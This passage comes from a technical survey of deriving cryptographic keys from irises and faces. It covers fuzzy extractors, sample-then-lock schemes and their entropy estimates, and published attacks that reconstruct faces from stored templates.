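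The obfuscated program still contains the sketch, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could extract it and learn as much as before. The lower bound therefore still holds, but attackers with realistic computing power can't extract the information. Efficiency is the main obstacle, since Cachet and colleagues say even their improved conversion is not yet practical.

For readings with enough min-entropy, the constructions compare as follows:

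| Construction | Key secrecy | Unguessability | Property hiding | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch from a fixed code, then extractor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sketch from a suitable random code, then extractor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obfuscated sketch that releases a random key | Against realistic attackers | Against realistic attackers | Yes-or-no properties, against realistic attackers | No |
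| Extractor alone, with no errors corrected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A sketch that discloses one sensitive bit

Suppose a sketch leaves 128 bits of min-entropy, and the helper string also includes one bit computed from the reading that correlates with sex, ancestry or a disease. The extra bit can lower the min-entropy by at most one, to 127. With ε = 2^−32, the guaranteed key length falls from 66 bits to 65, which is a very small loss by the standards of key secrecy and unguessability.

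The approver may see it differently. If the bit matches people's sex 90 per cent of the time, a thief's chance of correctly guessing an approver's sex rises from 50 to 90 per cent. For a disease that affects 1 per cent of people, suppose the bit is 1 for 90 per cent of those who have it and 10 per cent of those who don't. An approver whose bit is 1 then has an 8.3 per cent chance of having the disease, more than eight times the average risk. Any photograph of a named approver shows their sex and often their ancestry, so the information about disease is probably the more serious disclosure.

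Entropic security rules out this helper string because the definition covers every function of the reading, including the disclosed bit itself, which the thief can now predict perfectly. A definition that considered only the best guess about the disease would miss the leak, because the thief's best guess is "healthy" both before and after seeing the bit, and is right 99 per cent of the time either way. The proof by indistinguishable groups also protects people with rare conditions, but the reading needs min-entropy to spare. Restricting attention to 1 per cent of people can lower the min-entropy of their readings by up to 6.6 bits.

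Ordinary sketches may disclose such facts in practice. Dodis and colleagues give eye colour, ethnicity and risk of diabetes as examples of what a helper string might leak, and Dodis and Smith mention age. These are possibilities that the definitions allow, not measurements of deployed systems. There is some reason to expect parities to be poor indicators of traits. If four independent bits are each 1 with probability 0.6 in one group and 0.5 in another, each bit is a modest clue to the group. Their combined parity is even with probability 0.5008 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, which is almost no clue. However, the bits of real readings are correlated, which can make their parity much more informative. A min-entropy figure can't settle the question for a particular system, so somebody would have to test its actual parity checks against the traits.

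### What the attacker already knows

All these protections are useful only if the attacker cannot already predict the reading. Key secrecy, unguessability and property hiding assume this. Independence would limit what the attacker learns from the stored data, but would not protect a reading the attacker had obtained elsewhere.

Calil Faleiros and de Oliveira Filho (2026), in *HHK*, measured what happens when the assumption fails. They built a processor that lets sensors on the same body agree on a key by timing the wearer's heartbeats, and then attacked it. The processor uses a fuzzy commitment whose code turns 42 message bits into 128, so its public helper data can give away up to 86 bits about each reading. In data from people on a day trip, the heartbeat intervals contained less information than that, and an eavesdropper who knew only the wearer's average heart rate recovered 39.4 per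 cent of the session keys. This is consistent with the theory of secure sketches, which guarantees that at least m − (n − k) bits of entropy remain, where m is the entropy of the reading, and so guarantees nothing when the reading starts with less entropy than the sketch gives away.

A public photograph can also make a face reading easier to guess. Dodis and colleagues account for this in their definitions by measuring min-entropy given any side information the attacker has. If a photograph yields a reading within the tolerance, the attacker can recover the key, even from a private fuzzy extractor. Wichs and Zirdelis openly accept that their obfuscated program is useful only to people who can predict the target and offers no meaningful security against them.

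Even a photograph outside the tolerance can void the guarantee. Suppose an attacker of the 511-bit fingerprint code has an image whose reading is known to differ from the enrolled one in at most 100 places. The code corrects only 85 errors, so the recovery procedure may well fail. But only about 2^360 strings lie within distance 100 of the attacker's reading, so the enrolled one has at most about 360 bits of min-entropy left, fewer than the 435 that the sketch can reveal. The attacker may still have no practical way to find the enrolled reading, but the min-entropy bound no longer rules out finding it. A designer therefore has to estimate the min-entropy of an approver's reading for someone who has seen every published picture of that approver.

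## How strong a key an iris or a face can give

A sketch-based fuzzy extractor can only make a key from the min-entropy that remains after the sketch has leaked some of it. Researchers have estimated both the min-entropy of an iris and the amount lost through the sketch, and the loss can be larger than the iris's min-entropy.

### The entropy budget of an iris

Demarest, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *FiveEyes*, do the sum for a neural network that turns an image of an iris into 1,024 bits. Two readings of the same eye differ in about 19 per cent of those bits on average. Correcting a fraction µ of errors in n bits takes about n · h(µ) bits of stored data, where

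h(µ) = −µ log₂ µ − (1 − µ) log₂(1 − µ)

With µ = 0.19, h(µ) is about 0.70, so the sketch needs about 718 bits. If the 1,024 bits were independent coin tosses, 306 bits of min-entropy would remain, enough for a 128-bit key with ε = 2^−80.

But iris bits are far from independent. The usual way to allow for this is a test by John Daugman, a pioneer of iris recognition. It compares readings of different eyes and works out how many independent coin tosses would give distances with the same spread. If the distances, as fractions of the reading's length, have mean d and standard deviation σ, the number of tosses is

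N = d(1 − d) / σ²

For 1,024 fair tosses, the standard deviation of the fraction of heads would be about 0.016. A standard deviation of 0.05 would correspond to only 100 tosses, however many bits the reading has.

According to Demarest and colleagues, even optimistic tests put the entropy of these iris readings below 250 bits. They compared four ways of training the network, which gave readings with 56 to 185 bits of entropy. Based on their error rates, the four versions would need 718 to 814 bits of correction data. Training that raised the entropy sometimes raised the error rate too. One version had 132 bits of entropy, compared with 56 for the first, but its error rate was 24 per cent instead of 19.

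Subtracting 718 from 250 gives a negative number, so the code-offset bound guarantees no key bits. *Robust and Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-entropy Rate Randomness Sources* (2024) explains that a sketch-based extractor that corrects t errors in n bits needs at least t log₂(n/t) bits of min-entropy to produce any key. For 195 errors in 1,024 bits, that is about 467 bits, so 250 bits falls short of this less demanding condition too.

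Irises can be hard to guess even when the budget is negative. Suppose there were 2^100 equally likely readings, all far apart. Guessing one would be infeasible, but a 718-bit sketch would almost certainly be consistent with only one of them, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find it. In that case the weakness would be in the sketch, and a method that stored something else might still produce a strong key.

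### Fuzzy min-entropy

The best any method could do depends on how hard it is to guess a reading that is close enough to the enrolled one. Fuller, Reyzin and Smith (2016), in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, call this quantity fuzzy min-entropy. For an unknown reading W and a tolerance of t errors, it is

−log₂ max_w\* Pr[distance(W, w\*) ≤ t]

where w\* is the attacker's single best guess. With seven random bits and a tolerance of one error, an exact guess succeeds once in 128 tries. A guess that need only be close succeeds 8 times in 128, since it covers its seven neighbours as well. The min-entropy is 7 bits but the fuzzy min-entropy is 4.

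Every fuzzy extractor needs high fuzzy min-entropy, because any close guess yields the key, however clever the design.

The false match rate limits the fuzzy min-entropy. If a random stranger's reading matches with probability f, an attacker's best guess matches with at least that probability, so the fuzzy min-entropy is at most log₂(1/f). At NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000, that is 13.3 bits. A key as strong as 128 random bits would require strangers to match less than once in 10^38 tries.

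High fuzzy min-entropy is necessary, but no known practical extractor works for every source that has it. Of the known candidates that Demarest and colleagues list, some use general-purpose program obfuscation, some need exponential time, and one relies on a new mathematical assumption that amounts to assuming the scheme is secure. Practical designs therefore need readings with some other helpful structure as well.

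### Sample-then-lock

*Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-Entropy Distributions* (Canetti, Fuller and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, first presented in 2016, that stores many locked copies of the same key. Each copy opens with a different small sample of the reading's bits. The method doesn't correct errors. If the later reading has errors, most samples will contain at least one, but a single error-free sample is enough to unlock the key.

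The lock is a digital locker, a form of encryption that stays secure when its password is hard to guess but not uniformly random. It also stays secure when many lockers have related passwords, as they do here. Someone who tries a wrong password learns only that it is wrong.

Enrolment has four steps:

1. The system picks a random key, 128 bits long in FiveEyes.
2. It picks many random subsets of the positions in the reading.
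3. For each subset, it takes the enrolled bits at those positions and uses them as the password of a digital locker that contains the key.
4. It stores the lockers and the lists of positions, and discards the reading and the key.

When the approver returns, the system takes the same positions from the new reading and tries each locker in turn until one opens. Take the approver with the enrolled reading 1011001110 and the later reading 1010001111, which differ in the fourth and tenth positions. With samples of three bits, three of the lockers might behave like this:

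| Positions | Enrolled bits | Later bits | Locker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 | 111 | 101 | Stays shut |
| 2, 5, 10 | 000 | 001 | Stays shut |
| 3, 6, 8 | 101 | 101 | Opens |

FiveEyes builds its lockers from a standard hash function. The system hashes the sampled bits together with a fresh random value and XORs the result with 128 zeros followed by the key. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the right bits gets the zeros back, which confirms that the rest is the key.

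Three-bit samples would be trivial to guess, but long ones rarely match. If one bit in five is wrong and errors are independent, a 60-bit sample is error-free with probability 0.8^60, or about 1 in 650,000. This is why real systems store hundreds of thousands of lockers. Each extra bit in a sample adds at most one bit of security and requires 25 per cent more lockers to keep the same chance of success.

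Sample-then-lock requires that random samples of a reading be hard to guess, which depends on how the entropy is spread through the reading. Suppose a 1,000-bit reading consists of 200 random bits, each repeated five times. A sketch that corrected errors in 19 per cent of the bits could reveal about 700 bits, far more than the reading's 200 bits of min-entropy. Sample-then-lock has no correction data to subtract from the entropy, and a random sample of 60 positions would usually contain about 53 different random bits. If the reading instead had 200 random bits and 800 that were the same for everyone, its min-entropy would still be 200 bits, but the sample would contain only about 12 random bits, too few for sample-then-lock to be useful.

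Sample-then-lock also hides properties of the reading, as a private fuzzy extractor does, because someone who can't open a locker learns nothing from it. A single number therefore measures how well both the key and the iris reading are protected. This holds only if attackers have realistic computing power and the hash function makes a good digital locker. Researchers have proved the latter for an idealised hash function, but not for the real one.

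### How the 32-bit claim failed

*Cryptographic Authentication from the Iris* (Simhadri, Steel and Fuller, 2019) applied sample-then-lock to photographs of real irises. According to Demarest and colleagues, the system used a million lockers, accepted 60 per cent of genuine attempts and had a claimed security of 32 bits. *Reusable Authentication from the Iris* (Fuller, Simhadri and Steel, 2017), a preprint of the same work, acknowledged that 32 bits was too few for a system that relied on the iris alone. An earlier version of the preprint had claimed 45 bits.

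Even 32 bits was an overestimate. *A Secure and Practical Sample-then-lock Scheme for Iris Recognition* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes two attacks on such schemes, one that recovers the key and one that recovers the enrolled iris reading. Each takes fewer than 2^20 attempts (about a million), while 32 bits of security would imply about 4 billion.

Both attacks rely on some samples being much easier to guess than others. Every locker contains the same key, so an attacker can get the key by opening only the easiest one. The bits that open it also reveal part of the iris, which makes the rest easier to find.

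Simhadri and colleagues estimated the average min-entropy of ten samples, in line with the security proof that Canetti and colleagues published. Demarest and colleagues found a mistake in that proof, which treated every sample as if it had the average min-entropy. The theorem still holds in its general form, which says that security grows as samples become harder to guess, but the strength of a particular system depends on its weakest sample. For one set of 500,000 samples, Demarest and colleagues estimated a median min-entropy of 67 bits and a minimum of 52. Simhadri and colleagues' 2019 method would have given 66 bits for the same set, overstating its strength by a factor of about 16,000.

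Zhu and colleagues also proposed a repair that chooses the samples separately for each iris, which allows much larger samples. Demarest and colleagues object that a thief may learn something about the person's iris from the choice of samples, a possibility the repair's analysis leaves out. FiveEyes uses the same samples for everyone.

### FiveEyes

FiveEyes improves on the 2019 system by training its neural network to make readings of different eyes hard to guess as well as easy to tell apart, and by favouring the more useful bits when it draws samples.

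Some bits of an iris reading are much more reliable than others. Let p be the probability that a bit agrees in two readings of the same eye, and q the probability that it differs between two different eyes. FiveEyes draws each bit with probability proportional to

p^(ζ / h(q))

where h is the binary entropy function again and ζ is a number the designer chooses. Suppose two bits both vary evenly between people, so that h(q) = 1, and one agrees 90 per cent of the time while the other agrees 80 per cent of the time. With ζ = 20, the system is about ten times as likely to draw the first. Dividing by h(q) penalises bits that are reliable only because they are nearly the same for everyone. Setting ζ to 0 treats all bits alike, while a very large ζ draws the same few bits over and over, so that one error can spoil almost every sample.

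The lockers are only as strong as the weakest sample, so Demarest and colleagues then discarded the weaker ones. The effect was large:

| Samples kept | Bits per sample | Weakest sample | True accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250,000 | 80 | 37 bits | 51% |
| Strongest 200,000 | 80 | 50 bits | 45% |
| All 500,000 | 95 | 52 bits | 14% |
| Strongest 400,000 | 95 | 65 bits | 12% |

Dropping a fifth of the samples added 13 bits of estimated strength with little loss of accuracy. Some of this gain may be luck, however, because the same test irises appear to have been used both to choose the strongest samples and to measure their strength. A sample that scored well by chance would have been more likely to be kept.

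Neither recommended setting would suit an approver who had to rely on it. If attempts were independent, an approver would need a little over two on average at a true accept rate of 45 per cent, and about eight at 12 per cent. Attempts probably aren't independent, because someone whose enrolment image was poor might fail repeatedly.

Demarest and colleagues report that taking three images and using the majority value of each bit raised the true accept rate from 51 to 81 per cent with the 80-bit samples and from 14 to 41 per cent with the 95-bit samples. Those figures are for the full sets, whose weakest samples have 37 and 52 bits. The researchers expect a similar gain of about 30 points for the recommended sets. They also suggest adding a password, which they count as another 22 bits. That would bring the two recommended settings to 72 and 87 bits, but the approver would have to remember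 the password and could give it away.

Speed is less of a problem. On one core of an Apple M1 processor, enrolment with 200,000 lockers took 44 seconds and producing the key took 8.6 seconds on average. A failed attempt takes about 20 seconds, because the software tests about 10,000 lockers a second and stops early only if one opens. As the algorithm is written, the lockers take up about 19 megabytes per person.

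### The 105-bit result

*Fuzzy Extractors are Practical* (Shukla, Demarest and colleagues, 2025) reports 105 bits at a true accept rate of 92 per cent. By comparison, the best FiveEyes setting with a 90 per cent accept rate had an estimated 35 bits in April 2024. That estimate came from only ten samples, so the weakest of the full set was probably lower.

Shukla and colleagues, who include most of the FiveEyes team, credit a better sampling method, a neural network trained specifically for sample-then-lock, and a tighter security analysis. They say the analysis nearly doubles the security under reasonable assumptions. The FiveEyes proof left room for an improvement of about that size. If the weakest sample has ν bits of min-entropy, the proof limits the success of an attacker who makes s guesses to

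s(s + 1) / 2^ν

With ν = 65, this bound reaches 1 after about 2^32.5 guesses, or 6 billion, so the proof alone supports only about half of the 65 bits claimed. An attacker who guesses passwords one by one would succeed with probability at most about s / 2^ν, so the square in the bound probably comes from the method of proof and not from a real weakness.

The practical difference between these figures is easiest to see as computing time. Demarest and colleagues estimate that optimised software could test roughly a million lockers a second on one processor core. At that speed, the claims compare as follows:

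| System | Strength | True accept rate | Time for one core to try every guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhadri and colleagues, as claimed | 32 bits | 60% | 72 minutes |
| Such schemes, as attacked by Zhu and colleagues | Under 20 bits | – | About a second |
| FiveEyes, 80-bit samples | 50 bits | 45% | 36 years |
| FiveEyes, 95-bit samples | 65 bits | 12% | 1.2 million years |
| Shukla and colleagues | 105 bits | 92% | 10^18 years |

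Ten thousand cores would do the 36 years of computation in about 31 hours, so 50 bits would not protect a key that a well-funded attacker badly wanted. The attacker would also guess offline, on their own machines, where NIST's limit on consecutive failures has no effect. Nobody could try 2^105 guesses, though that is about 8 million times fewer than a 128-bit key would need. NIST recommends that fewer than 5 per cent of genuine attempts fail. An accept rate of 92 per cent falls a little short of that, but retries would make it tolerable for approvals made a few times a month.

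If the 105-bit figure is right, the main technical objection to deriving keys from irises largely disappears, at least for an attacker who has never seen the approver's iris. Shukla and colleagues say the only statistical assumption they need is that their min-entropy estimate is accurate, and that no system could avoid this assumption. That is a fair description, but the estimate could still be wrong.

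### What a few hundred irises can show

An estimate of key strength may rest on little data. For FiveEyes, Demarest and colleagues used ND-0405, a University of Notre Dame collection of 64,980 near-infrared images of both eyes of 356 people. They trained the network on left eyes, used 70 right eyes to measure the reliability of each bit, and tested on the other 286. Like most researchers in the field, they treated a person's two eyes as independent.

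The 286 test eyes form 40,755 pairs. If no two eyes produced matching readings, that would suggest that matches are rarer than about one in tens of thousands, which corresponds to roughly 15 bits. More images of the same eyes do not help much, because the number of different people stays the same. Any estimate of 50 or 65 bits therefore depends on extrapolating from the spread of distances between readings and on assuming that readings behave like a series of coin tosses.

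Min-entropy depends on how likely the most common reading is, which may have almost no effect on the spread that Daugman's test measures. Suppose a software flaw gave one eye in a hundred the same reading, perhaps because of drooping eyelids, while the rest behaved like 185 fair coin tosses. An attacker who guessed that reading would be right 1 per cent of the time, so the min-entropy could not exceed 6.6 bits. But only one comparison in 10,000 would be between two of the affected eyes, so Daugman's test would still give about 182 bits.

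Somebody inspecting the data might well notice a flaw that common. But if the flaw affected only one eye in a thousand, a sample of 286 would have about a 97 per cent chance of containing no more than one such eye, and so no suspicious pair. The attacker could still open one record in a thousand with a single guess. There is no evidence that any published iris system has such a flaw, but the test can't rule it out. Demarest and colleagues acknowledge that a provably accurate estimate would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the entropy.

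The formula matters too. FiveEyes multiplies the number of coin tosses by the Shannon entropy of each, which measures average unpredictability. Shukla and colleagues use a stricter version, as quoted in *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers*:

e = −N log₂ max(d, 1 − d)

This is the min-entropy of N tosses that come up heads with probability d. The older and newer versions agree when different eyes differ in exactly half their bits. If they differ in 40 per cent, each toss counts for 0.97 bits under the older version and 0.74 under the newer, so an estimate of 65 bits would fall to about 49. The difference matters for the FiveEyes network, which gained some of its estimated entropy by letting the average distance move away from one half.

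The best check of the 105-bit figure would be for an independent team to repeat the analysis on a much larger and more varied set of eyes and look for groups of people whose samples are unusually alike. This could show that the figure is too high, as Zhu and colleagues showed for the 2019 system, but it could not prove the full 105 bits.

### Faces and fingerprints

Results for faces are weaker. In 2021, Zhang, Cui and Yu claimed 45 bits for a face system that uses an error-correcting code. Shukla and colleagues object that the claim assumes face readings are independent of the code, which is hard to verify. A worst-case bound must allow for the code revealing exactly the information that was hard to guess. Assuming independence rules this out, but a neural network's outputs have a complicated structure that nobody designed with the code in mind.

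*Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers*, from a team at JPMorganChase, applies a version of sample-then-lock to faces. The system turns each face into 4,096 bits and hashes 250,000 samples of those bits. For samples of 110 bits, the team estimates that the weakest sample has 74.3 bits of min-entropy. This result looks better than that of FiveEyes, and it comes from a much larger test, with about 100,000 identities.

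But the faces were synthetic, with two pictures of each invented person made by an image generator. In the test behind the 74.3-bit figure, everyone had the same two similar expressions. The entropy estimate therefore measures how much the generator's faces vary, which may differ from how much real faces vary. The team fixed the expressions to approximate the accuracy of commercial face recognition, which is much better than the public model they used. When expressions varied, accuracy was poor, and the samples had to be so short that they contained little entropy.

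For that case, the team suggests mixing a secret key into the hashes and keeping the key in a protected part of the server's processor. Security would then depend on the hardware rather than the face, much as it does with an encrypted template.

Another way to measure strength is to count how often strangers' readings match. *Closing the Performance Gap in Biometric Cryptosystems* does this for an improved fuzzy vault, using modern neural networks for faces, irises and fingerprints. It considers an attacker who has the stored record, knows the algorithm and tries other people's readings until one opens the vault. The strength in bits combines the number of readings needed for a 50% chance of success with the amount of computation each attempt takes.

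| Body part | True accept rate | False match rate | Readings for an even chance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 99.6% | 0.61% | 114 | 10.7 bits |
| Face | 91.9% | 0.022% | 3,100 | 15.2 bits |
| Iris | 98.1% | 1.7% | 40 | 9.2 bits |
| Iris | 92.4% | 0.12% | 590 | 12.7 bits |
| Fingerprint | 98.5% | 1.8% | 37 | 8.4 bits |
| Fingerprint | 95.1% | 0.10% | 690 | 12.1 bits |

At almost the same true accept rate, one iris system has a measured strength of 12.7 bits and another an estimated strength of 105 bits. They use different images, neural networks and rules for what counts as a match, so the lower figure does not refute the higher one. Part of the gap may be a real advantage of networks and samples designed for making keys. But the vault's 12.7-bit figure comes from observed false matches, and it would be impossible to check 105 bits that way. The JPMorganChase test compared 1,000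 outsiders with as many as 100,000 enrolled identities, or 100 million pairs, and even with no false matches, that would confirm only about 27 bits.

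## Recovering a face from one stolen record

In several published face schemes, the stored record contains enough of the biometric reading for a thief to rebuild a picture of the person. Estimates of key strength don't account for this, because they assume that an attacker can only guess.

The international standard for protecting biometric data, ISO/IEC 24745, sets three requirements for stored records, as Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, explain:

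- Irreversibility: nobody can feasibly recover the reading from the record. Where the reading produces a key, this has to cover close substitutes too.
- Unlinkability: nobody can tell that two records, such as a bank's and an employer's, belong to the same person.
- Renewability: an organisation can replace a leaked record with a new one from the same body part, much as it would reset a password. *IDFace* (2025), a design for searching encrypted face records, adds that the replacement must be no less secure.

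A record can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, if two organisations stored the same plain hash of an error-free, unguessable reading, neither hash would reveal the reading, but anyone could see that the hashes matched. Testing irreversibility takes only one record, while unlinkability and renewability concern several records of the same person.

### When everything stored leaks at once

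Whether a record is irreversible depends on what else the thief has. Prabhakar and colleagues assume full leakage, in which the thief takes everything the system keeps permanently, including helper strings, hashes, random seeds and any stored keys. The thief also knows the algorithms, can run the face software on other pictures, and has public photographs of other people. The thief lacks only the data that exists briefly during enrolment or login, such as the camera image.

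The testing standard ISO/IEC 30136 has a similar worst case, the full disclosure model. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues, 2025) adopts it for aid agencies' phones, which somebody could steal and take apart. The paper cites Afghanistan, where the Taliban obtained biometric devices that the US Army had left behind and used them to find out who had dealt with the Army.

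*IDFace*, which encrypts its records, instead assumes that an attacker can't get the decryption key, for example because it is kept in tamper-proof hardware. An AI company could reasonably assume the same of a key in a well-protected hardware module. But a fuzzy extractor is meant to work without such a key, so it is fair to test it under full leakage.

The closest comparison is a leaked password database. A careful website mixes a random value, called a salt, into each password's hash and stores the salt with the hash. A thief who takes both can only guess passwords, usually starting with those exposed in earlier breaches. Someone trying to recover a face can similarly start with public collections of photographs. Unlike a guessed password, however, a guessed face only has to be close to the original. The system also computes the sketch from the face itself, whereas a salt is unrelated to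 the password.

### Why the offset gives away the face

A model inversion attack reconstructs a model's input from its output. Against face software, it turns the list of numbers the software outputs back into a picture of the face. Even without a picture, the numbers can reveal a person's sex, race, age and hair colour, according to *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026).

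Prabhakar and colleagues tested whether a fuzzy extractor prevents this. Their main target was Facial-FE, a face system for which Zhang, Cui and Yu had claimed 45 bits of security. It is a code-offset scheme that uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in place of an error-correcting code. The system divides the face reading into blocks, finds the lattice point nearest to each block, and stores the offset between the block and that point. One version uses blocks of 8 numbers with the E8 lattice, and another uses blocks of 24 numbers with the Leech lattice.

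Suppose, for example, that a one-dimensional lattice has points at the multiples of 10 and the enrolled reading is 43. The nearest point is 40, so the system stores the offset −3. If a later reading is 46, the system adds −3 to get 43, rounds that to 40, and subtracts the offset to recover 43.

A thief who knows the offset knows where the reading lies relative to the nearest lattice point, but not which point that is. If readings were spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, the thief would still have 100 candidates. If they all lay between −15 and 15, only −7, 3 and 13 would remain. Real face readings resembled the second case. In the E8 version, most coordinates of the nearest lattice point were zero, so the offset was close to the reading with its signs reversed.

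Facial-FE always uses the nearest lattice point, whereas the original code-offset construction picks a codeword at random. Picking the lattice point at random would not fix the problem. In the example, the system might pick 70 and store 27 instead of −3, but an attacker could still work out from either number that the reading is 3 more than a multiple of 10.

The offset also helps a thief tell the right person from the wrong ones. It moves the enrolled reading exactly onto a lattice point, so the same person's other readings land nearby and mostly round to that point. Another person's readings, moved by the same amount, often straddle a boundary and round to different points. Using photographs of about 10,000 people, the team estimated that this cut an attacker's uncertainty about the derived value from 3.6 bits to 0.02 with E8, and from 5.0 bits to 0.06 with the Leech lattice. The starting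 figures are low because the schemes confuse many people with one another. The false match rates, 11.2 per cent for E8 and 3.3 per cent for the Leech lattice, would alone limit the uncertainty to about 3.2 and 4.9 bits.

Some leakage is unavoidable, but it breaks the scheme only if it leaves too little uncertainty, such as three candidates instead of 100. Prabhakar and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call the weakness fundamental to any code-offset scheme whose lattice fits the readings badly.

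### How often the attack succeeded

The team's attack, PIPE, produces a picture of a face from a stolen record without any photograph of the victim. They trained it on 9,177 people from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and tested it on 1,000 others from CelebA and 1,000 people from each of two other collections, CASIA-WebFace and LFW. The face software was Facenet, which represents each face as 512 numbers.

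They measured success by whether the unprotected face software matched the reconstruction to the original as the same person and, separately, by whether the protected system accepted the reconstruction. For comparison, they measured how often the system accepted a photograph of a random other person. The ranges below cover the three collections.

| Stored record | Judged the same person | Accepted by the system | Random photograph accepted |
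|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected reading | 99.9–100% | 99.9–100% | 0.9–1.5% |
| Facial-FE, E8 | 99.3–99.8% | 99.5–99.9% | 9.8–12.3% |
| Facial-FE, Leech | 61.6–65.1% | 68.8–72.9% | 3.0–4.0% |
| Facial-FE, Leech, random point | 61.4–66.5% | 68.5–73.8% | 3.0–4.0% |
| Snapper-FE, the team's replacement | 0.4–1.1% | 3.6–4.0% | 4.1–4.4% |

Facial-FE accepts a picture only if every block matches, so an accepted picture reproduces the derived value exactly. If an approver's signing key came from that value, the thief would get the key as well as the face in more than two thirds of cases, without having to fool a camera.

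The tests may overstate the attack's success in two ways. The threshold for "the same person" was loose enough to accept 0.6 per cent of strangers on CelebA, sixty times NIST's limit, so some reconstructions would probably fail a stricter check. The team also tuned Facial-FE to accept about 92 per cent of genuine attempts on CelebA, whereas its designers made their security claim for a setting that rejects 70 per cent of them. A stricter setting needs a finer lattice, which should leave less information about the face in the offset. The results therefore show that Facial-FE is insecure at a usable setting, but they do not directly test the 45-bit claim.

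### A new lattice for each enrolment

Prabhakar and colleagues also studied a scheme that draws a new random lattice every time somebody enrols. A thief can't learn in advance how faces sit on a lattice that nobody has used, so a single record is much harder to exploit.

However, the record is still the reading plus a random lattice point. Averaging enough records of the same person, from repeated enrolments or breaches at several services, cancels out the random parts and leaves the face. In the team's experiment, small numbers of records gave an estimate almost unrelated to the reading, while roughly ten million gave a nearly perfect one.

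The team considers ten million records practically achievable. That is hard to believe for an approver, who might enrol a few dozen times in a career. The number falls if the scheme uses a smaller range of values, so a designer could not assume every version is equally safe. Accuracy is a more immediate problem. On CelebA, the scheme accepted 73.1 per cent of genuine attempts and 6.4 per cent of strangers.

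### Snapper-FE

The team's proposed replacement, Snapper-FE, avoids the leak by storing no offset. It converts the 512 numbers into 504, divides them into 21 blocks of 24, and rounds each block to the nearest point of the Leech lattice. It then hashes each point with its own random key and stores only the keys and the hashes. Like the salt in a salted password hash, the keys are unrelated to the secret.

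Without an offset, the system can't correct a reading that falls on the wrong side of a boundary. On the one-dimensional lattice, 43 rounds to 40 but 46 rounds to 50, and the two hashes are unrelated. Few genuine readings match in all 21 blocks, so the system accepts any reading that matches in at least 4.

As tested, Snapper-FE gives a yes-or-no decision rather than a repeatable key. Different blocks may match on different days, so there is no fixed string to make a key from. It could protect the templates in a server-matching system, but approval would still depend on the single match bit that Itkis and colleagues criticise. The approver's signing key would have to come from somewhere else.

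On CelebA, the true accept rate was 83.5 per cent and the false match rate 4.0 per cent, compared with 91.1 and 0.6 per cent for unprotected readings. The true accept rate was 67.1 per cent on CASIA-WebFace and 89.4 per cent on LFW, with false match rates of about 5 per cent on both. In a separate test on CelebA, taking a majority vote over 25 images instead of using one raised the true accept rate from 85.1 to 93.4 per cent and cut the false match rate from 4.6 to 1.3 per cent, which is still 130 times NIST's limit.

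PIPE did no better against Snapper-FE than random photographs. The face software matched at most 1.1 per cent of its reconstructions to the right person, so the records seem to hide people's appearance well. The system is much worse at rejecting strangers. At a false match rate of 4 per cent, photographs of 17 random people have an even chance of including one that the system accepts, and a thief with the stored records can test them offline.

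The paper's figures depend on the version. The October 2025 version proposed a different scheme, L2FE-Hash, and tested PIPE against Facial-FE and a method based on random projections. It reported success rates above 47 per cent in every setting and above 89 per cent in most. Those results don't apply to Snapper-FE, which appears in the 2026 revision.

### What the security proof assumes

Prabhakar and colleagues prove that Snapper-FE's hashes look almost uniformly random if each block of the rounded reading has at least h bits of min-entropy, even for someone who knows all the earlier blocks. The leftover hash lemma then limits the length of each block's hash, with h in place of m̃, and all 21 hashes together are within 21ε of uniform. The min-entropy assumption is weaker than those of earlier proofs that required uniform or bell-shaped readings. But the proof is useful only if h is large,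 and the team leaves open how large it is for real people.

The scheme's false match rate suggests that h is small. If 4 per cent of strangers match in at least 4 blocks, then strangers match in at least 0.16 blocks on average. At least one of the 21 blocks must therefore match between strangers with probability at least 0.16/21, or about 1 in 131. That block has at most about 7 bits of min-entropy. With h = 7, even a one-bit hash needs ε = 1/16. Then 21ε = 21/16, which exceeds the maximum statistical distance of 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the system as tested.

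The proof also requires universal hash functions, while the tested version of Snapper-FE uses BLAKE2b, a fast cryptographic hash, which the team describes as a heuristic choice. This means the evidence for the scheme is experimental, though none of this amounts to an attack on it.

Part of that evidence is an entropy estimate on CelebA. The test that had almost eliminated the uncertainty with Facial-FE reduced it only from 12.50 to 12.45 bits with Snapper-FE. This is good evidence that the particular leak is gone, but it can't establish high security, because a dataset of 10,177 people could show at most about 13.3 bits, even if everyone appeared equally often. The estimate also averages bits across enrolments instead of averaging the attacker's chances first, so it could hide a few people whose records are easy to guess.

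No other scheme using the same face software could meet the team's ideal of making a close reading infeasible to find, because on CelebA about one stranger in 170 is already close enough.

### Resistance to known attacks

The randomised version of Facial-FE would have looked secure before PIPE. Bob, the most directly comparable earlier attack, succeeded against 99.8 per cent of unprotected CelebA records but only 0.8 per cent of those protected by randomised Facial-FE. PIPE succeeded against 66.5 per cent of the protected records. Snapper-FE has withstood the same four attacks, including one by its own designers, but nobody has yet reported an attack designed specifically to exploit what it stores.

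PolyProtect scrambles face readings with secret polynomials. Stragapede and colleagues chose it for aid agencies partly because they judged it irreversible. But Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues recount that when the polynomials were chosen at random, a stronger attack than the designers had considered could recover a close approximation of the reading. The remedy is to keep drawing new polynomials until that attack fails. The test is strict, since the attack counts as successful even if the recovered reading is only as close to the original as the nearest 20 per cent of strangers' readings. Still, the polynomials are selected to resist one particular attack, and a better one might invert them, just as a new kind of attack showed that the iris lockers of 2019 were weaker than they had looked.

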